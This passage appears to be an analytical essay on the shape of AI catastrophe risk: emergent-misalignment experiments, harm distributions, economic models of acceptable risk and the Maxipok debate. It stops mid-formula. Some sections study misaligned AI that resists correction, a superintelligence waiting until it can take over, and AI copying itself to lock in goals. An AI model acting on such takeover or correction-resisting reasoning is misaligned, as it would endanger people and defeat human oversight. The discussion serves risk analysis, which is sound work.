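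*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data produce broad misalignment through the same small set of directions in a model's internal activity, which existed before the harmful training. Blocking those directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had no harmful training produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%.

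A common cause makes copies of a model more likely to fail together, which is one way an upper cluster of harm could form. But the effect in these experiments varies in degree. In the work on shared directions, misalignment increased as more of the direction was added. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions.

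The most systematic comparison is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items. Training on harmless answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in quite different ways, so harmful training doesn't produce one common pattern of bad behaviour. They also point out that published misalignment rates depend heavily on the questions, the AI system that grades the answers, and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned.

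These experiments are weak evidence for large correlated failures over many small independent ones, but they aren't evidence for a gap in the distribution of harm. The tests measure what models write in answer to questions, and a model that writes about exterminating people may have neither a plan to do it nor the means.

### Why a record without disasters fits both shapes

The absence of disasters is weak evidence, as a short calculation shows. Suppose researchers have measured the harm from 1,500 incidents, about as many as the MIT tracker holds, and call an incident a disaster if it is at least a million times as harmful as the smallest one. Suppose also that the mix of incidents below that level is the same under the heavy-tailed and bimodal distributions. If none of the 1,500 incidents is a disaster, researchers can compare the two distributions only by how likely a disaster is under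 each.

If harm follows a power law with an α of 0.6, the chance that an incident is a disaster is 10^−3.6, or about 1 in 4,000. For the bimodal distribution, that chance is the probability in the upper peak. If that chance is p and the incidents are independent, the probability of no disasters in 1,500 incidents is (1 − p)^1500.

| Distribution | Chance that an incident is a disaster | Chance of no disasters in 1,500 incidents |
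|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, α = 0.6 | 1 in 4,000 | 69% |
| Bimodal, rare upper peak | 1 in 10,000 | 86% |
| Bimodal, common upper peak | 1 in 1,000 | 22% |
| Bimodal, upper peak impossible until AI can take over | None so far | 100% |

Someone who started with equal confidence in the first two rows would end up 56% confident in the bimodal distribution, because 0.86/(0.86 + 0.69) is 0.56. The record is stronger evidence against a common upper peak. Someone who started with equal confidence in the first and third rows would end up only 25% confident in the bimodal distribution.

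More years without a disaster would only slowly help distinguish the rare upper peak from the heavy tail. It would take about 20,000 incidents without a disaster to make the record 20 times as likely under the peak as under the tail. This estimate assumes that past incidents are a fair sample of future ones, which is false in the case shown in the table's last row.

Medium-sized incidents would be more informative if researchers recorded their losses in deaths or money. With an α of 0.6, about 24 of the 1,500 incidents should be at least 1,000 times as harmful as the smallest. A count near zero would be strong evidence against that heavy tail, while a count near 24 would support it over that range. Even then, a gap could still interrupt the power law at higher levels of harm.

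## How does the shape change expected harm?

Expected harm is the average of all possible losses, weighted by probability. Under a very heavy tail, it depends almost entirely on the chance of total loss, as it does under a bimodal distribution. The shape matters more for deciding which precautions are worth taking and for what people can learn from the disasters they survive.

### Expected deaths

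The bimodal case is simple. If total loss L has probability p, and harm otherwise averages m, expected harm is

$$E = pL + (1-p)\,m \approx pL$$

If the upper cluster has a probability p of 1% and a loss L of 8 billion deaths, it contributes 80 million expected deaths. Even if the lower cluster averaged 100,000 deaths, it would add only about 0.1% to that.

For a heavy tail, it helps to count deaths one at a time. The millionth death happens only if a disaster kills at least a million people, which has probability S(1,000,000). Adding up these probabilities for every possible death gives the expected number of deaths, which is the area under the exceedance curve. If the curve is a power law that reaches S(L) at the cap, then S(x) = S(L)(L/x)^α, and for α below 1

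$$E \approx \int_0^L S(L)\left(\frac{L}{x}\right)^{\alpha} dx = \frac{L\,S(L)}{1-\alpha}$$

The integral starts at zero, although a real power law starts at some minimum loss. The error is tiny when α is well below 1 and the minimum is far below the cap.

Disasters that kill everyone contribute L·S(L) to expected deaths, which is a share of 1 − α. Partial disasters contribute the remaining α.

The median expert told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050. That forecast also covered events that only cost money, but suppose for this example that every event kills at least 50 people. If deaths follow a power law from 50 up to 8 billion, the results are as follows.

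| α | Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Share from disasters that kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4% | 833 million | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.4% | 142 million | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.03% | 4.3 million | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.0007% | 148,000 | 40% |
| 1.5 | Practically zero | 93 | Practically none |

A bimodal distribution with the same 1.4% chance of extinction as the second row gives about 113 million expected deaths, and the heavy tail gives 25% more. Most of the extra deaths come from disasters that kill more than 800 million people. Smaller disasters account for only 3% of the heavy tail's total. For expected deaths, a capped tail with an α of 0.2 is therefore close to a bimodal distribution. At an α of 1.5 the two are no longer similar, because nearly all the expected harm comes from disasters near the minimum size.

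### A small change in α is a large change in p

Researchers can estimate a power law's exponent, α, from smaller disasters, but their choice of α is still a guess about the chance of extinction. The curve covers a 160-million-fold range, from 50 deaths to 8 billion, and any error in α compounds across that range. Raising α from 0.20 to 0.24 halves expected deaths, just as halving p does in the bimodal case. The institute's forecasts imply exponents of 0.15 for rapid AI progress and 0.25 for slow progress, which give 343 million and 59 million expected deaths, respectively.

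Uncertainty about α also raises expected deaths. Giving equal weight to 0.2 and 0.4 yields 73 million expected deaths, mostly from the heavier tail, while using the midpoint of 0.3 yields only about 25 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made this kind of extrapolation for biological weapons. They took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism and extended the curve from one death to 5 billion, which gave each attack a chance of about 1 in 70,000 of killing that many people. They concluded that most expected casualties come from rare extremes, as in the table. For instance, most American deaths from terrorism happened on 11 September 2001.

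They guessed that one in ten attacks with more than 5 billion deaths would eventually kill everyone, rather than assuming that the power law continues to extinction. A power law capped at 8 billion deaths would put that share at 79%, so their guess lowers the chance of extinction about eightfold. It lowers expected deaths from these attacks by at most 31%, because even the survivable ones kill more than 5 billion people. Whether the last survivors die makes little difference to expected deaths, but it matters far more to anyone who also counts future generations.

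### Fewer disasters or smaller ones?

Preventing a fifth of all disasters, regardless of size, removes a fifth of expected deaths under either shape. Measures that limit the size of disasters are harder to compare.

In a power law with an α of 0.2, a disaster that reaches any given size well below the cap has a 63% chance of growing at least tenfold. Growing from 50 deaths to 8 billion takes about eight such steps. Suppose faster detection and better emergency planning cut the chance at each step from 63% to 50%, a reduction of about a fifth. Because the reduction compounds across steps, expected deaths fall from 142 million to 24 million. In a bimodal distribution, total loss happens in a single jump, so making that jump a fifth less likely removes only a fifth of the expected deaths.

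| Measure | Reduction in expected deaths, heavy tail (α = 0.2) | Reduction, bimodal |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth fewer disasters of every size | 20% | 20% |
| About a fifth less chance of growth at every step | 83% | 20% |
| A guarantee that no disaster kills over 800 million | 84% | 90% |
| Every disaster half as powerful | 13% | 0% to 50% |

In the last row, halving a disaster's power saves nobody if the disaster could kill everyone several times over. A power law with a low α includes many disasters this powerful. So does a bimodal distribution if the AI systems in its upper cluster have far more destructive power than they need to kill everyone. If they have only just enough, halving it could save half of humanity.

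The large benefit in the second row depends on the precautions working at every scale and on the largest disasters growing out of smaller ones. A plan for containing outbreaks of a pathogen could meet both conditions. It would do much less against a superintelligence that waited until it could win, because there would be no small outbreak to contain.

Economists have also compared frequency with severity. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model catastrophes that arrive at random and either kill a random fraction of people or destroy a random fraction of everyone's consumption. For the deadly kind, the harm depends on an adjusted arrival rate

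$$\lambda'_d = \frac{\lambda_d}{\beta_d+1}$$

where λ_d is the number of catastrophes per year and 1/(β_d + 1) is the average fraction of people killed. Halving the average death toll is worth exactly as much as halving the number of catastrophes. The spread of death tolls around that average makes no difference.

The spread does matter for lost consumption. The adjusted rate becomes

$$\lambda'_c = \frac{\lambda_c(\eta-1)}{\beta_c+1-\eta}$$

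where η is risk aversion and 1/(β_c + 1) is the average fraction of consumption lost. With η at 3, reducing the average loss from 10% to 5% lowers the adjusted rate by 59%, so it is worth more than halving the frequency. Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst losses. If β_c falls to η − 1, the rate becomes infinite, which is the condition that Weitzman and Nordhaus disputed for climate change.

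Martin and Pindyck treat deaths differently because they assume that survivors carry on as before. They defend this assumption with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on survivors' consumption. The assumption is much less plausible for a disaster that kills half of humanity.

### What a medium-sized disaster teaches

If harm follows a single power law, every disaster is evidence about how likely the largest ones are. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an α of 0.2 and an α of 0.4, and the first AI disaster with at least 50 deaths kills more than 50,000. A toll that high has a 25% chance under the lower exponent and a 6% chance under the higher one, so the forecaster should now be 80% confident in the lower. The expected number of deaths from the next such disaster rises from 118 million to 184 million.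 If the first had killed fewer than 50,000, the expected number would have fallen to 105 million.

In a bimodal distribution, the size of a medium disaster is weak evidence about the upper cluster, because total losses have a different cause. How the disaster happened matters more than how many people it killed. A software fault that blacked out a country's hospitals and killed 50,000 people would barely change our estimate of the chance of an AI takeover. A failed takeover attempt that killed 500 would be alarming, because it would show that an AI system had both the goal and the willingness to act on it.

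The shapes also differ in how much warning people get. In the two distributions tabulated at the beginning, a disaster that kills at least 80,000 people leaves survivors 90% of the time under the heavy tail but only a third of the time under the bimodal shape. If such a disaster would frighten governments into effective precautions, the heavy-tailed world is considerably safer than its expected deaths suggest, because the calculation leaves out those precautions.

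Survivors who judge the danger by the average of past disasters will underestimate it. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) treats war deaths as a heavy tail with an upper limit and calculates a "shadow mean", the average that the fitted distribution implies. With the lower of the thresholds it uses, the shadow mean is almost three times the average of the recorded wars, because the record is too short to include the largest possible ones. The problem is worse for AI disasters, because no record can include extinction. With an α of 0.2, even an endless record of survivable disasters would average 47 million deaths per disaster, while the true average, including extinction, is 229 million.

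### Jones's all-or-nothing catastrophe

Economists who study AI catastrophe have mostly modelled a single event that kills everyone or nobody. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of this risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, using AI for T years raises consumption at a rate g, and each year carries a chance δ of extinction. People should continue until

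$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. It rises as people get richer and have more to lose.

Suppose AI brings 10% annual growth (g) and a 1% annual chance of extinction (δ). People should then stop running it when the value of life, v, reaches g/δ, or 10. If risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), v rises slowly, so they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, v rises much faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is already below the current value of life, so they should not start.

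A richer version of the model has a one-time risk. If U₀ is welfare without advanced AI and U_AI is welfare with it, given survival, the largest acceptable chance of extinction is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}$$

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
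| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little to welfare when risk aversion is 2 or more, because utility then has an upper limit that rich people are already near. Longer lives add much more, since a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

Jones notes that his model treats the certain death of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases. He adds that many people instinctively think extinction is worse, which would justify accepting less risk. Within the model, however, treating the harm as all-or-nothing doesn't change the results as long as δ is the expected fraction of people killed.

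### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks what safety is worth. Without any spending the chance of extinction is δ₀. Spending x lowers it to

$$\delta(x) = (1-f)\,\delta_0 + f\,\delta_0\,e^{-ax}$$

where f is the fraction of the risk that money can remove and a measures how well the money works. If s is the share of income that people should spend on safety, then

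$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \varepsilon \times \delta(x) \times V$$

Here ε is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. US officials value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. With a 1% risk and a very low ε of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

Jones's main calculation assumes that money can do more to reduce the risk. The 1% risk comes after ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Counting only people now alive, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. When Jones ran the model 10 million times with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was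 zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described two worst cases: a superintelligence that wipes people out and an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands. A virus could easily kill a tenth or half of humanity instead of everyone, so we should check how disasters of that size would change his answer.

### Adding partial catastrophes

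Suppose the chance that everyone dies is still 1%, but smaller disasters are also possible and follow a power law with tail exponent α. Expected deaths then rise by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The model depends only on the expected fraction of people killed, so the test is to replace δ₀ with that fraction.

| Assumption | Expected fraction killed | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance that everyone dies, no partial disasters | 1% | 15.8% |
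| 1% chance that everyone dies, α = 0.2 below that | 1.25% | 18.2% |
| 1% chance that everyone dies, α = 0.24 below that | 1.32% | 18.8% |
| 1% chance that at least a tenth die, α = 0.2 | 0.79% | 13.3% |

A higher α would add more expected deaths, but α can't go much above 0.24. If the power law starts at 50 deaths and total loss has a 1% chance, a larger α would put the chance of a 50-death disaster above 100%. Partial disasters on a single power law can therefore raise expected deaths by at most about a third. Halving the assumed risk lowers Jones's estimate of the best spending to 8.3%, a bigger change than adding partial disasters makes.

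The last row shows why the source of the 1% matters. Survey estimates are often for the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, and using such an estimate as the model's chance of extinction would overstate the optimal level of spending.

Survivors' losses would push the other way. With the utility function from Jones's earlier paper and a risk aversion of 2, a disaster that kills half of humanity and halves the survivors' consumption causes 58% of the welfare loss from extinction, compared with 50% if the survivors stay as rich as before. This correction to expected harm is modest, and a larger one could come from the effect of spending. Jones assumes that spending lowers the chance of the event, but if it also made disasters less likely to grow at every step, as in the comparison of precautions above, the same money would prevent many more deaths.

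### Growiec and Prettner

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow the catastrophe to come later. They describe a sequence in which AI that can do all human work arrives (with probability p₁) and takes over decision-making (p₂). It may be misaligned from the start (p₃), or it may begin with good goals but later go wrong and resist correction (p₄). The chance of doom is

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)\,p_4$$

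If all four probabilities are 50%, it is 19%. A takeover by an AI with lasting good goals brings very fast growth, and they ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept to get that growth. If a misaligned AI would kill everyone at once, the largest acceptable p₃ is 1 − W₀/W_A, where W₀ is welfare without a takeover and W_A is welfare after a good one. This has the same form as Jones's cutoff.

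The preferred case assumes that growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year, risk aversion is 1.5 and people discount the future at 3% a year. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, it must come at least 196 years after the takeover for the planner to accept it. Even with a risk aversion of 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

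Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% is far below Jones's cutoffs mainly because they put a much higher value on life. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses 6, based on estimates of what people pay for safety. Replacing 430 with 6 raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%, and this change alone has a larger effect than any plausible change in the shape of the distribution.

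Whether a takeover kills people makes a comparable difference. Growiec and Prettner's definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment, but their calculation treats every misaligned takeover as immediate extinction. If instead half of humanity dies, which is about what Greenblatt expects from a takeover, and survivors' consumption stays at today's level forever, the acceptable risk doubles to 0.56%. If nobody dies and consumption stops growing, it rises to 73%, whatever value one puts on life. Few people would accept a 73% chance of permanently losing control of the future. The model produces this figure because it includes only consumption and survival, so it treats a takeover without deaths as a long period of economic stagnation.

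Other economists have questioned whether misalignment leads to death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work such as Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) includes a middle outcome, in which households survive a sudden leap in AI but lose part of their share of consumption to the owners of AI companies. Its model gives extinction a utility of zero, so making extinction more likely *weakens* households' reasons to block AI, because it leaves less weight on the outcomes in which they survive and lose out. A harsher penalty for extinction reverses the result. Once a model includes partial losses, its conclusions can depend on how much worse extinction is than the losses people survive.

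## When is the chance of existential catastrophe all that matters?

If future generations count, extinction is far worse than almost any disaster that people survive. Some philosophers have concluded that people who care about the very long run should concentrate on lowering the chance of existential catastrophe. That would be right if the value of the future fell into two narrow clusters and people could change only the probability of each. If people can also affect how good a surviving civilisation becomes, the probability of catastrophe isn't enough to rank their options.

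### Bostrom's rule

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) compared two ways of helping future people: settling space sooner and making it more likely that humanity settles space at all. By a conservative estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

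He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's 2003 calculation shows that safety matters more than speed, but it doesn't compare safety with improving the civilisation that survives. He acknowledged this limit in a later remark quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026). He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously.

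The rule also depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom reckoned that if only existing people matter, and none of them will live to benefit from settling space, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considered that roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else.

### Two ways to improve the future

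MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of an action into two parts. Let x be the action and b a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they control. P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they take the action, and K_x is the expected value of the future if they take it and no catastrophe happens. P_b and K_b are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action improves expected value by

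$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

In their main example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, lowering its value by 5%. If a surviving future without the world government has a value (K_b) of 100, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Forming the world government therefore causes a net loss of 4% of the value of that future, although anyone following Maxipok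 would choose it. It would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

Work that reduces existential risk can affect both terms. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) notes that a world that needs saving is probably less coordinated than average, so its future is probably worse. Suppose people would survive in 80% of cases, with an average value of 100, and a safety measure raises the survival rate to 90% by saving worlds worth only 40. The formula gives an existential impact of 10 and a trajectory impact of −6, for a total gain of 4. Valuing every saved world at 100 would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.5.

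### What Dichotomy would have to mean

MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok as a claim about the decisions with the highest stakes for the long term. In these decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

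The main premise behind this claim, called Dichotomy, concerns the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, this difference has a very strongly bimodal distribution, with one cluster near zero and the other at some high value, and no action can move outcomes outside these two clusters.

Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok takes two further assumptions. People must be able to change the probability of the catastrophe cluster by a meaningful amount, and differences in value within a cluster must be very small compared with the gap between the clusters.

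For example, suppose every surviving future is worth between 99 and 100. Improving a surviving future can add at most 1. If people can raise the chance of survival by five percentage points, doing so is worth about 5, and Maxipok is a good guide. If they can raise it by only a tenth of a percentage point, doing so is worth about 0.1, and a small improvement within the upper cluster could be worth ten times as much.

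In the world-government example, the future is worth 0 or 100 without the government and 95 with it, so neither option has outcomes in the middle of the scale. Maxipok fails because the loss from lowering the upper cluster from 100 to 95 outweighs the gain from preventing extinction. A forecaster could therefore be right that the distribution is bimodal today and still choose badly by following Maxipok.

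The position of the upper cluster matters too. The next table compares the gain from removing all existential risk with the gain from making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one. The first row is an added example, and the other rows use MacAskill's figures.

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the future if people avoid it | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from perfecting every surviving future |
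|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% of the best | 18% | 8% |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% |

MacAskill's view is close to the second row, where the gain from perfecting surviving futures is 36 times as large. But a large problem may be hard to solve. He considers this the best objection to his position and concludes only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

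### Would survivors converge on the best society?

Bostrom supported the two-cluster picture by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might later achieve 90%.

Growing wealth could drive this convergence if people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their moral ones. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + y/1,000, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral goals. They do best by spending 1,000 on themselves and the rest on moral goals. Someone with 1 million would spend 99.9% of it on moral goals, despite caring about them only weakly.

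MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants have no such limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest, they can compete for resources forever. Even people who spend nearly everything on moral goals could have the wrong goals and, for example, build endless temples to their god instead of doing good.

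They also imagine an immortal dictator with total power. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear arguments that could change their mind. This example shows that a surviving civilisation needn't converge. It is weaker evidence about societies in which many people can argue and bargain, and those could still converge more often than not. But Dichotomy requires convergence to be almost certain.

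### Is there a ceiling on value?

Near-best futures would also be common if value had a fairly low upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people, which they call Common-sense utopia. Intuitively, no future is so good that people should give up a guarantee of this society for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

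A limit of this kind makes the value of an outcome a function of total wellbeing:

$$V = f\left(\sum_i v_i\right)$$

Here v_i is the wellbeing of person i, and f always increases but never exceeds some maximum. One such function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which approaches 1. If Common-sense utopia contains 2 units of wellbeing, its value is tanh(2), or about 0.96, and a future with ten times as much wellbeing is worth barely more.

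For this to support Dichotomy, the limit must be low enough that most futures in which humanity survives come close to it, but high enough that today's world doesn't. Oddly, if the total covers the whole universe, the wellbeing of ancient societies and distant aliens also affects what people should do today. And if the universe already contains a vast amount of wellbeing, humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Over that distance the curve is almost straight, so the limit makes no practical difference.

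Applying the limit only to humanity's own contribution avoids these problems, but the result then depends on how one combines good and bad things. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and no bad. The tanh function gives these results:

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the bad first, then apply the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
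| Apply the limit to each separately, then add | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Only the first method makes near-best futures easy to reach. With the second, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars could lose half its value because of misery around one of them. But the first method also implies, strangely, that when good and bad are vast and almost equal, adding one small utopia can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. A ceiling on value therefore supports Dichotomy only under quite specific moral assumptions.

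### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A third defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy may be vastly better than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". For example, if classical hedonism is right, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per joule. In their precise version of the claim, other likely uses with positive value are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best ones. If the claim is true, the future would be enormously good if a civilisation filled the universe with valorium, and worth almost nothing by comparison if it didn't. A heavy tail in the value of different uses would then produce two clusters in the value of the future.

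One argument that only the chance of existential catastrophe matters is that almost all *possible* arrangements of matter are worthless. But this tells us little about which arrangements are likely. General Motors makes working cars, even though most possible arrangements of matter aren't working cars.

Reports of human experience give mixed evidence on whether its intensity is heavy-tailed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity follows a Pareto distribution, the chance of a ratio of at least two is 2^−α, so α would have to be below 1, which means a very heavy tail. But the respondents were relying on memory and had no common unit of intensity.

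On the other hand, perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does the same. People's choices are also evidence against a thousandfold difference. Few would swap ten years as good as the best moments of their lives for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. However, people didn't evolve to feel as much pleasure as possible, so other minds might be capable of far better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right on this evidence.

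### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups could control different parts of space. If the groups that want valorium hold 30% of the resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth 30% of the maximum. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would slightly improve the future without preventing any drastic loss. This is MacAskill and Assadi's most convincing objection because it also undermines the convergence argument. Some groups might converge on the best society while others don't.

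If the future were divided among very many groups, its value could again fall in a narrow cluster. If 10,000 equal groups each had an independent 10% chance of choosing valorium, the future would nearly always be worth between 9% and 11% of the maximum. But Dichotomy would still be false, because anything that raised each group's chance to 11% would shift the whole cluster.

Their other general objection is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best uses of resources are. Averaging a two-cluster distribution with a smooth one puts probability between the two clusters, as with the mixtures of forecasts described earlier.

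How much this matters depends on how confident a person is in Dichotomy. Suppose the 5% loss in the world-government case happens only if Dichotomy is false. Someone who is 90% sure of Dichotomy should then expect a 0.5% loss and a 1% gain from preventing extinction, so they should choose the government, as Maxipok implies. Someone less than 80% sure should reject it. Maxipok is therefore still a reasonable guide for people who are nearly convinced of Dichotomy, as long as the stakes are similar whether or not it is true.

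The stakes might differ between moral theories. On some ways of comparing the theories, the best futures are far better if valorium exists. That possibility would then dominate the average, and Dichotomy could still hold despite the uncertainty. MacAskill and Assadi answer that the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories on which the best use of resources is 100,000 or 10 billion times as good as ordinary ones. Unless confidence in these theories falls quickly enough as the multiples grow, the average has no limit. As with Weitzman's difficulty, the result depends on where someone cuts off the extremes.

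### Do only catastrophes last?

Maxipok could be right even without Dichotomy if dictatorships, wars and changes in values all faded over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. AI systems that killed everyone and built their own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so people following it wouldn't work on AI alignment.

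They also think some changes could last. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking its goals against backups. Star systems may be easy to defend, in which case the first division of space could be permanent. Even a temporary advantage might matter. A dictator could use ten years in power to secure another twenty, and by then AI might be able to make the regime permanent.

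MacAskill and Assadi think such a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Nobody has data to test that, but a much lower probability could still matter. A 10% chance that a 5% loss lasts forever is an expected loss of 0.5%, which is as bad as adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction.

### Cotton-Barratt's weaker version

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects in a collection of his forum posts, *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, that this analysis attacks too strong a version of Maxipok. He argues that a rule of thumb doesn't have to be right every time, and that to abandon it, people would need both proof that better actions exist and practical guidance for finding them. He also finds the strong form of Dichotomy implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom held it.

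His weaker version concerns lock-ins with predictable long-term effects that move the future away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of them leave a future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so are themselves existential catastrophes. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But he thinks the claim could be enough to guide many decisions.

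Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten bad lock-ins leave 5% of the future's value and the rest leave 60%. The average loss is then 89.5%, and the milder lock-ins account for only 4 percentage points of that. Working on the milder ones would make sense only if the same effort could prevent about 21 times as large a share of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a model that partly supports Cotton-Barratt. As in the argument that value is fragile, the value of the future is the product of several factors. But here the factors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48, and one at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. About 81% of futures are worth less than a tenth as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

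Yet this model has no upper cluster, because probability declines smoothly as value rises. Raising the average of one factor from 0.5 to 0.75 increases expected value by half. Cotton-Barratt's claim that most shortfalls are drastic can therefore be true even if Dichotomy is false, and improving the futures in which humanity survives can still be very valuable.

His version also counts more things as preventing existential catastrophe, such as avoiding a mistake about the rights of digital minds or the division of space that would lose more than 90% of the future's value. MacAskill and Assadi recommend work on both problems as part of a wider category, "grand challenges", defined as events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The two sides would therefore agree about many projects. The weaker claim is a reasonable basis for using Maxipok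 as a first guide to choosing problems, but a poor one for accepting a known, permanent loss in exchange for a small reduction in extinction risk.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than extinction, for example if they contained astronomical amounts of suffering. Writers call the chance of such futures s-risk. Under Maxipok, extinction and a future of mass suffering count equally as failures to reach an OK outcome.

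In the next example, a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a future of mass suffering −300.

| Option | Good future | Extinction | Mass suffering | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 19% | 1% | 77 |
| A | 83% | 14% | 3% | 74 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80 |

Option A gives the best chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, but it has the lowest expected value. Option B is the best of the three, although it doesn't change that chance at all. The formula for existential and trajectory impact misses B's benefit because it gives every catastrophe a value of zero. If W_x is the expected value of the future when a catastrophe happens under action x, the full formula is

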